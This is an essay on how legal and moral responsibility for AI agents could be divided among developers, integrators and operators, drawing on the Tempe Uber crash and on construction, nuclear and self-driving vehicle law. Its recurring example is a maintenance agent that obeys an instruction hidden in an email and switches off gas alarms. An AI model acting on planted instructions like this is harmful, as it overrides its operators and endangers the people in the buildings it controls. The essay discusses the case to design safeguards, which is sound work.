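People can also take on responsibility before anything happens. A hospital might appoint a doctor to answer for a diagnostic system, with the power to restrict or withdraw it. If the system later makes a mistake, the doctor has to investigate and correct the mistake, even if nobody could have predicted it.

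Such an appointment is fair only if accepting the role doesn't mean accepting blame for everything. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues therefore base moral responsibility on "answerability". People are answerable for something if others can properly ask them to justify it, and whether they deserve blame depends on their reasons. The doctor might explain that the hospital tested the system on similar patients and that its error rate was lower than the staff's. That could be a good answer even though one patient came to harm.

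Answerability also fits how safety engineers try to learn from accidents. If every admission leads to punishment, people hide their mistakes. Ryan and colleagues discuss Munch's argument that responsibility gaps may be welcome because they spare people unfair blame, but reject leaving the gaps alone, since unclear responsibility can itself expose people to unfair blame and prevent others from learning what went wrong.

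### Many hands

In Matthias's examples, nobody has enough control. The problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980, arises when enough knowledge and control exist but are divided among so many people that nobody seems to be at fault.

An agent can fail too often even when every component meets its own specification. Suppose an operator can tolerate errors in 1% of an agent's tasks. The agent has four components from four firms, and each component fails in 0.5% of tasks, which its specification allows. If the failures are independent and any one of them spoils the task, the agent fails in about 2% of tasks, twice the rate the operator can accept. This happens because nobody set or checked a standard for the whole agent.

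Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the problem has changed since the days when each piece of software came mainly from one organisation. Firms now build products from online services that other firms continue to control and update. The supply chain can also change from one use to the next, for example if a camera system sends an image to a second company's service only when it detects a face.

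Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a firm can know about its supply chain the "accountability horizon". A firm usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps the firms one step beyond them, but a fault can spread further. If a facial recognition service works badly for some groups of people, every product built on it inherits the fault, and the firms that sell those products may not know where it came from.

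They conclude that managing risk across these chains is difficult, if not impossible, because often no firm knows enough about both how the AI was made and how people use it. That is too pessimistic for many agents. The property company and the integrator dealt directly with each other, and a list of connected devices would have revealed the alarms. The horizon is a better explanation of why the model developer and the tool supplier knew nothing about the danger.

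Researchers also disagree about which way to trace responsibility along the chain. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) traces it downstream, towards the user. A model can propose a terrible action, but the integrator's software doesn't have to carry it out, and the agent's owner doesn't have to run that software. Burgess therefore gives the owner ultimate responsibility for the agent.

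This fits the gas alarm case in one respect, since the integrator's harness could have refused the command. But the ability to refuse commands is of little use to a firm that can't recognise which ones it should refuse. Burgess also allows terms and conditions to transfer responsibility for safe use to the end user, while acknowledging that people often agree to them with little thought.

*The Conscience Fallacy* instead criticises existing rules for stopping at the model, and proposes tracing responsibility back to the people whose judgement the model reflects. Large numbers of people may have written the training data and rated the model's answers, so treating them all as responsible would make the problem of many hands worse. Tracing their influence might still help the developer find and correct a bad pattern in the model, a task only the developer can complete.

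### The nearest human

The opposite failure is to hold one person responsible too quickly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

An employee who approves an agent's actions could easily be held responsible for them without being able to control them. Samsami cites research finding that rules requiring human review often make people responsible without giving them the information, time or standing to do the job. The review makes the system look controlled even if the reviewer can't control it.

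A death in Tempe, Arizona, shows how this can happen. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over in an emergency but was looking at a phone and intervened too late.

America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the driver's distraction as the immediate cause, but it also found serious failures at Uber. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg. According to Ryan and colleagues' account of the investigation, the software lost the information about her path each time and could not predict the collision correctly. The system could brake only in a limited way and relied on the driver. Uber had assessed the risks inadequately and did not monitor whether its drivers were paying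 attention, although people tend to stop watching a machine that usually works.

The NTSB also criticised weak government oversight and noted that Herzberg was crossing illegally and that drugs may have impaired her judgement. Ryan and colleagues, citing Macrae (2022), add that Uber's staff were under pressure to deliver and felt discouraged from raising safety concerns.

In 2019 prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the court imposed three years of supervised probation.

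Vasquez bore some responsibility, because watching the road was the driver's main task. But only the driver faced criminal charges, although Uber had designed a system that depended on constant human attention and had done too little to keep drivers attentive. Uber settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability, which Ryan and colleagues regret because it meant no court examined the company's civil liability.

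### A map of who was responsible for what

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024), from the University of York, presents a way to make such imbalances visible. It starts from the formula "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", where A can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and O can be a decision, an action or an omission. It separates role responsibility (the tasks and duties that come with a position) and causal responsibility (a contribution to the outcome) from legal and moral responsibility. These distinctions draw on earlier work by the same group, now published as *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025).

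An analyst first draws a map of each actor's tasks, the information each one needs and who supplies it. The analyst then goes through the map asking what could go wrong, using prompts such as "late", "never", "unassigned" and "duplicated". After an accident, a second map shows what did go wrong and how each actor's role turned into another kind of responsibility. The later paper's map of the Tempe crash includes these results:

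| Actor | Role before the crash | What went wrong | Responsibility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test division | Assess risks, develop the driving system, train and monitor drivers | Inadequate risk assessment and monitoring | Morally answerable as an institution |
| Driving system | Warn of a collision | The warning came late | Causal only |
| Safety driver | Watch for collisions and intervene | Insufficient attention and late intervention | Morally answerable; criminally liable for endangerment |
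| Pedestrian | Follow the rules of the road | Crossed illegally at night | Causal; answerable if she had survived |

This map shows that several of Uber's failures had already made the driver's failure more dangerous. It also shows the many-hands problem inside Uber, since the public reports named no individual as responsible for the poor risk assessment.

Firms can also use the method before an accident. Ryan and colleagues apply it to an AI system that predicts complications of diabetes. The training data had more missing values for poorer patients, which could make predictions worse for them. The map shows which people and organisations contribute to the data, so the developer can assign tasks to reduce the problem and record the remaining risk.

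In the gas alarm case, a map would probably have listed a task such as "identify the devices that protect life" with nobody's name beside it. Showing that gap would have been useful even though the roles of developer, integrator and operator were all filled, because a firm can fill a role without knowing every task that belongs to it.

The method doesn't measure how much each actor contributed, and the team wants to develop a richer model of causes. Both examples are also demonstrations by the method's designers. They show that it can organise the facts of a known accident, but not that firms using it have fewer accidents.

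### When agents from several firms interact

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents, sometimes at other companies. Suppose a heating supplier's agent requests that a building's gas detection be turned off while an engineer services the heating, and leaves it to the building's staff to turn it back on. The property company's agent turns it off and leaves it to the engineer to turn it back on. A third firm's scheduling agent marks the job complete when the engineer leaves. Each agent has followed its own firm's instructions, but the gas detection is still off.

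Samsami cites empirical work in which a substantial share of failures in multi-agent systems arose when one agent handed work to another. Each agent may have a competent owner, yet nobody can see when one agent accepts another's mistake as fact. Gabison and Xian describe how such failures can spread from agent to agent, and warn that making only the coordinating agent's provider liable would give the other providers no reason to improve.

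Srinivasan (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2026) argues that the law still assumes a person chose a particular system for the job. A coordinating agent may choose other agents while it works, in which case no person selected the combination or knew about it. Product liability rules for components fit badly because they assume a manufacturer chose which parts to combine. A victim may also be unable to show which agent caused the harm.

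Victims may still be able to recover compensation. Gabison and Xian explain that American courts can apply joint and several liability when they can't separate the causes, and may infer negligence from the accident itself if a system is too opaque to examine. These rules don't determine how the firms should divide the payment or which agent needs repair.

Srinivasan also suggests that when several companies are involved, California's AB 316 leaves it unclear which of them are prohibited from blaming the AI. The law probably prohibits all of them from doing so, so the harder question is how much each should pay.

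### Shared records and what they cost

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record every time one agent hands work to another. It would show which agent acted, which developer built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, because the record is of little use if nobody knows whose agent acted. Legislators would then decide how to divide liability, perhaps by presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer can show otherwise.

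Parts of the technology already exist. OpenTelemetry, an open software project, has published a common format for tracing agents' actions. The American standards agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, with identity as a priority. Srinivasan argues that a law requiring firms to use such tools is still missing.

A common format would help firms that can't see the whole chain. According to Cobbe and colleagues, these firms may not know who will later need their records, so they don't know what to keep. But an identity that names only the developer would not be enough. In the gas alarm case, investigators would also need to know which integrator designed the permission and which operator left the approval step off.

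Srinivasan does not estimate the cost, but storage alone should be cheap. If a firm's agents make 10,000 hand-offs a day and each record takes 20 kilobytes, the records add up to about 73 gigabytes a year. At two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a year's records for another year would cost less than 18 euros.

Other drawbacks are harder to reduce. Records of a maintenance agent's work would contain tenants' messages and perhaps details of their health or when they are away. Anyone who stole the records could also find passwords and trade secrets. Firms would have to change their software to a common format, control who may read the records and delete them on time. This would burden a small integrator more than a large one. Firms could reduce the burden by keeping full records for gas alarms and payments and shorter ones for harmless tasks such as booking a meeting room, although a task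 that seems harmless can turn out to matter later.

Records also don't guarantee a fair result. In Tempe, investigators reconstructed how the software's classification of Herzberg changed before the crash and documented Uber's failures in detail, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

### What naming a duty holder would change

Appointing a duty holder can close a responsibility gap if the knowledge and control already exist and somebody only needs to bring them together. Other gaps remain after the appointment, though they may be harder to see.

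| Source of the gap | What a named duty holder could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A task belongs to nobody | Assign it and check that someone does it | Tasks that nobody thought of |
| Each firm knows only part of the danger | Collect the information and require changes | Facts beyond the holder's reach |
| Each component is good enough but the whole is not | Set and test a standard for the complete agent | Rare combinations that tests miss |
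| Other firms' agents join during the work | Restrict which agents may take part | Unknown agents, if the holder can't exclude them |
| Nobody could reasonably have predicted the action | Explain the accident and prevent a repeat | Harm for which nobody deserves blame |
| A reviewer lacks time, information or authority | Nothing, if the reviewer is the named holder | The original danger, with someone to blame for it |

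Appointing a duty holder is useful even when an accident was unpredictable, because the duty holder can still stop the agent, investigate and warn other users. The accident doesn't by itself show that the duty holder did something wrong.

The greater danger is naming someone who can't do the job. If the property company made its caretaker responsible for the maintenance agent but gave the caretaker no access to the agent's permissions and no way to stop it, the tenants would be no safer. After the gas leak, the company could blame the caretaker, and investigators might stop before examining the people who had connected the agent to the alarms.

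## How should duties for AI agents be divided?

Lawmakers could make the operator answer for everything its agent does, put the main duty on the model developer, license one firm to answer for the whole system, or give each firm duties that match what it knows and controls. Construction law is the most developed example of matching duties to roles, but agents differ from buildings in ways that affect which firm can fulfil which duty.

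### How far the comparison with construction holds

Much of the comparison holds. In both industries, early design choices limit what later firms can do, many firms contribute to the result, and firms fail to pass on facts that would reveal a danger.

The comparison is weaker for the client, because a building client can choose and instruct its designers. The property company could tell its integrator which devices the agent may control, if the integrator listens to small customers, but it can't tell a model developer to retrain a model and probably has no contract with the developer. If it had to check on the developer as a construction client checks on its principal designer, it would have a duty it had no power to meet.

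One model also serves many projects. An architect can write a note about one warehouse roof, but a developer with 100,000 business customers would need about 60 full-time staff to give each customer an hour's advice a year. The developer is more like the manufacturer of the roof light, and the integrator more like the architect who chooses it. The manufacturer can publish how much weight its product will bear, but somebody closer to the building has to work out whether people will walk on it.

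Agents also change much faster than buildings. A description of a roof light may stay accurate for decades, but a safety file for an agent goes out of date when the developer updates the model or the operator connects a new tool. Besides requiring a file to be handed over on completion, the law would therefore need a rule about changes.

The people at risk also differ in whether they can warn others. Construction workers attend a site induction, may see the hole in the roof and must report it. The tenant did not know the agent existed, so could not have warned anyone about it. Rules for agents would need another source of warnings, such as compulsory incident reports.

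### General health and safety law as a model

Britain's construction regulations rest on a broader law, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. In evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, the charitable foundation Carnegie UK (2022) proposed using that Act as the baseline for regulating AI. Each industry's existing regulator would enforce the Act's general duty of care. Carnegie UK argued this would avoid the need for a separate AI law and stop companies from claiming AI is too novel for ordinary scrutiny. It had earlier used the Act as the model for its proposals on social media, which the government partly adopted in its Online Safety Bill.

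The Act may already apply to AI suppliers. Section 6 puts duties on anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work. In a 2018 parliamentary answer, the government said that the section covers AI and machine learning software, and that suppliers must develop tests good enough to show that their products are safe. Carnegie UK complains that this fact has remained little known.

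The government's reading would have required a British integrator to test the maintenance agent before selling it. The developer's position is less clear, because it made a general-purpose model with no particular workplace in mind, and a minister's answer does not bind the courts. The Act concerns health and safety, so it would not have protected PocketOS's database. Section 6 also doesn't cover a consumer's personal agent. A general duty of care is a good minimum, but it does not specify which firm should have separated the alarms from the radiators.

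### Should the operator answer for its agent as an employer does?

Making operators liable for their agents, as employers are for their staff, would be simple, and victims would know whom to sue. The operator chose to use the agent, profits from it and can usually switch it off. Operators would also have a strong reason to buy safer agents, so suppliers would have to compete on safety.

Data protection law already makes organisations responsible for the output of the systems they use. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because the authority was responsible for the output it used.

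But an operator has much less control over an agent than an employer has over its staff, whom it can interview, train, discipline and ask to explain their actions. Reed and colleagues warn that an agent from an outside supplier may accept risks that its operator would not, and that the operator can't easily detect or correct this. If operators were fully responsible, a large bank might question its suppliers closely, but a property company with a few buildings would probably buy the same agent as before.

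Supporters can reply that employers don't fully control their staff either. Reed and colleagues expect businesses to accept the risk of a rogue agent as they accept the risk of a rogue employee. This is a good argument about compensation, since an operator can often insure against harm it could not have prevented. It is less convincing about prevention, because it relies on small customers to pressure developers whose standard terms they can't change.

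### Should the developer carry the main duty?

A developer that corrects a fault in its model corrects it for every customer. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an essay addressed to Britain's Labour Party, Ritchie bases the case for regulating models on this point. If the government wants models to resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, Ritchie argues, it can ask the few leading developers once instead of asking thousands of intermediaries that lack the expertise and means to do it. Ritchie compares regulating models to requiring seat belts in cars, which the law does in addition to regulating how people drive.

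Ritchie adds that only developers can reduce some dangers, such as a model that helps criminals hack a bank. Britain's AI Security Institute can warn developers about such dangers but can't force them to act, so Ritchie wants compulsory testing before release. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies should also remain responsible for harm further down the chain, even if somebody else misused the system. It points out that a nuclear operator is liable for harm caused by outsiders if its security was inadequate.

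Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) object in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen job applicants, and a single rule for all these uses has to ignore the details that make each one dangerous. Regulators are left with technical measures such as computing power, which are easy to define but are often weak indicators of harm. Testing is difficult for the same reason, because a model's score on a general benchmark may not predict how well it performs a real task.

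This is a stronger argument against relying on developers alone than against giving them any duty. Ritchie wants rules for models as well as for their use. Some weaknesses matter in almost every use. A model that follows instructions hidden in an email is dangerous whether it reads a landlord's messages or a bank's, and a developer can test for this without knowing where the agent will work. But no training would have taught the model which device number in the property company's buildings was a gas alarm. The developer's precautions against planted instructions might also have failed.

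### Should one licensed party answer for the whole system?

Britain takes a similar approach to self-driving vehicles. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government may authorise a vehicle only if it passes a "self-driving test". The vehicle must be designed or adapted to travel without a person controlling or monitoring it, and must be able to do so safely and legally. The test applies to particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass the test for motorways but fail it for city streets.

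Each authorised vehicle must always have an "authorised self-driving entity", a firm with general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The firm must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and its name appears in a public register.

When a vehicle has no one on board who is ready to take over, a second licensed firm, the operator, must detect and deal with problems during the journey. It must also keep the vehicle roadworthy, according to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) says one organisation might hold both roles.

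The Act also settles a likely dispute between the two firms over who must respond when a vehicle breaks a traffic law. The government can order the self-driving entity to prevent similar offences, unless the operator's failure to follow its own rules was the only cause. A person in the driving seat would generally not be criminally liable for how the vehicle drove itself, and so would face much less legal risk than the safety driver in the Tempe crash.

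Other parts of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would suit agents well:

- The government can suspend an authorisation when it suspects a breach, and investigate afterwards.
- Giving the government false safety information, or failing to provide information it requires, is a crime unless the firm took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison if the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone.
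- Regulations can require a firm to nominate a person to be responsible for the information. That person must consent, and shares the firm's criminal liability unless they took all reasonable precautions.
- A backstop procedure applies if the self-driving entity no longer exists.

Nobody yet knows how well this works. In June 2026 the government was still consulting on the safety standard (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). The draft requires vehicles to be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government planned to have detailed regulations in place by the second half of 2027.

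Nuclear law concentrates liability even further. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, which covers much of western Europe, only the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident there, whether or not it was at fault. Lawyers call this arrangement "channelling". Victims can't sue a supplier whose defective part caused the accident, and the operator can normally recover the money from the supplier only if their contract expressly allows it. The operator must have insurance or some other financial security.

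The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020) gives two main reasons for channelling. Insurers can offer only a limited amount of nuclear cover, which goes further if suppliers don't need their own policies, and victims avoid long disputes about who was legally liable. The first reason would apply to agents too. If the tenant could claim 500,000 euros from any of three firms, each would need that much cover, or 1.5 million euros in total, whereas channelling would require only one policy for 500,000.

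Channelling also protects the industry. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Brief Historical Context* traces it to the United States in 1954, when the government first let private companies own and run reactors, and any firm involved could have faced liability. A publication from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, says that suppliers, investors, lenders and insurers won't take part in nuclear projects without legal certainty about liability. Victims can receive very large sums under channelling, though not always from the operator's own funds. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, people evacuated after the Fukushima accident had received more than 11 trillion yen by late 2025, paid through a state-backed corporation.

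The drawback is that suppliers lose a financial reason to be careful. *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator*, a law journal article, examines whether nuclear architects and engineers should be liable as well. For AI agents, the incentive calculation showed that making only the operator liable can leave the cheapest precautions undone.

Supporters of channelling can answer that a licence can require the precautions that liability no longer encourages. To apply for a licence for the maintenance agent, an integrator would first have to get test results from the developer and a list of devices from the property company. This works only if the regulator can recognise a bad application. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima complied with formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge".

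Licensing would be excessive for most agents. The Paris Convention applies only to exceptional risks and leaves the radioisotopes used in hospitals and industry to ordinary law, because insurers cover them routinely. An agent that sorts invoices poses a similarly ordinary risk. Agents also lack an agreed standard like that of the careful and competent driver. Reed and colleagues suggest asking whether an AI system performs at least as well as a person would in the same situation. That test would have worked in the gas alarm case, since a competent caretaker would not turn off gas detection because of one line in an email.

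### Should duties match knowledge and control?

Reed and colleagues want to divide responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Operators in regulated industries would remain primarily responsible, but regulation would also cover the suppliers whose choices created the risk. Microsoft funded the research, and an AI supplier might welcome leaving primary responsibility with its customers, though it has less reason to welcome the proposal to regulate suppliers.

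The main attraction is that no firm has to do something impossible, and an inspector can ask each firm about its own work.

Suppliers may keep important information confidential, and customers may not know what to ask for. Duties based on "control" can also lead to disputes over who had it.

Regulators can sometimes influence suppliers through their customers, without supervising the suppliers directly. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource important work to make sure their suppliers report developments that could seriously affect the service, cooperate with the regulator and allow access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that this led suppliers to offer special terms for financial firms. The rule probably worked because banks are valuable customers, and a similar rule for landlords might achieve much less.

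Britain can also regulate some suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then assess its own risks and undergo a review every year, and it must test how it would cope with a failure. Reed and colleagues warn that foreign governments may object when Britain regulates their companies, and that suppliers could face contradictory rules from different countries. It would therefore be easier to require every developer to publish the same basic safety information than to let each country or industry write its own list.

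### The gas alarm under each arrangement

The table assumes that the integrator would be the licensed party, since it puts the agent together.

| Arrangement | Who must do what beforehand | Who faces inspection | Who pays the tenant | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator answers for everything | Property company limits the agent's access and turns on the approval step | Property company | Property company | The company doesn't know that an email can steer the agent |
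| Developer has the main duty | Developer trains the model to resist planted instructions and tests it | Developer | Developer | Nobody has to separate alarms from radiators |
| One licensed party | Integrator shows that the agent is safe for stated devices and uses | Integrator | Integrator or its insurer | The property company connects alarms after the licence is granted |
| Matched duties, no coordinator | Developer reports weaknesses; integrator separates permissions; property company lists its devices and turns on the approval step | All three | Firms at fault, under joint and several liability | Each firm does its own task, but nobody compares the results |
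| Matched duties with a coordinator | The same, and the coordinator checks the complete agent | All three and the coordinator | The same | Rare combinations, or a coordinator without enough time or authority |

Any of these arrangements could have prevented the accident if the responsible firm had been competent and an inspector had checked its work. They differ in how much depends on one firm. If the operator is accountable for everything, the tenant's safety depends on a company that knows little about AI. Matched duties would have put more than one safeguard between the email and the alarm, so one firm's mistake might not have led to an injury.

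The rules for preventing harm can differ from the rules for compensating it. The law could give each firm its own safety duties and still let the tenant claim full compensation from one insured party. That party could then recover money from any firm that had neglected its duty, unlike under the Paris Convention. The tenant would get paid quickly, and suppliers would still have a reason to be careful. A 2018 British law does something similar for self-driving vehicles by making the insurer pay the victim first and letting it claim from whoever was responsible.

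### What a coordinator for an agent would do

A coordinator's first task would be to keep a safety file, which could take the form of a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts. For the maintenance agent, they might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | This version of the model, these tools, and the devices in these buildings |
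| Objective | No command from the agent can turn off equipment that protects life |
| Argument | The agent's permission covers radiators only, and the control system rejects any other command |
| Evidence | A complete list of devices, and a test in which the agent tries to turn off each alarm |

Trying to write the third line would have exposed the problem, because the agent's permission extended beyond radiators. A checklist that asked only whether the agent had permissions and an approval step might have missed it. In a safety case, the author has to explain why the precautions are sufficient, and the reader should assume the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise.

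Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics say safety cases can create false confidence. Each agent's safety case should therefore be short enough for the operator's staff to use, and someone other than the author should review the safety cases of the most dangerous agents.

The coordinator would also approve changes to the agent. A new model, a new tool or access to another building would require a new test, including emails with planted instructions, but rewording a message to tenants would not. The developer and the tool supplier would have to announce significant changes in advance, because otherwise the agent in use could differ from the one the coordinator approved.

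Incident reports would go through the coordinator in both directions. If the agent tried to turn off an alarm in one building, the coordinator would tell the integrator, which could warn its other customers and tell the developer if the model was at fault. The coordinator would also pass reports from elsewhere to the property company's staff. Firms may report more openly if the person collecting the information isn't looking for someone to punish. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, independent inspectors look for the causes of incidents without assigning blame.

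Finally, the coordinator would need the power to stop the agent without first asking a sales or operations manager. Stopping everything can be dangerous, for example if the agent controls a building's heating in January, so the coordinator should be able to block one function and leave the building's ordinary controls working. The Automated Vehicles Act deals with a similar problem by requiring a vehicle to cope safely if a person doesn't take over in time.

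The integrator is usually the best candidate for the job because it can change the agent and test it as a whole, but it would be approving its own product. The property company knows its buildings but not the software. An independent specialist would be more impartial, but Britain's experience with the CDM co-ordinator suggests that an outsider who joins late and has little authority won't achieve much. A sensible default would be to give the job to the integrator for standard products and to the operator for agents it has heavily customised, with the option of hiring a specialist who has written authority to stop the agent.

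The cost would depend on how many customers share the work. Suppose a specialist charges 100 euros an hour and spends 24 hours setting up the property company's file, then 18 hours a year on changes, 6 on incident reports, and 16 on reviews and tests of the emergency stop. Setup would cost 2,400 euros, and each year after that would cost 4,000. The company pays 12,000 euros a year for the agent, so coordination would add a third to its yearly bill.

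If the integrator coordinated safety for 200 similar customers, it might spend 100 hours a year on work that benefits all of them and 5 hours on each customer. At the same hourly rate, that comes to 550 euros per customer. These figures are invented, but they show why a small firm would usually do better with a coordinator who looks after many copies of the same agent.

A coordinator costing 4,000 euros a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a 500,000 euro accident by 0.8 percentage points. At 550 euros a year, a cut of 0.11 points would be enough. That seems achievable for an agent connected to gas alarms, but not for one that only drafts letters. The law could therefore require a coordinator only for agents that can do serious damage, such as those that control safety equipment or can permanently delete important data.
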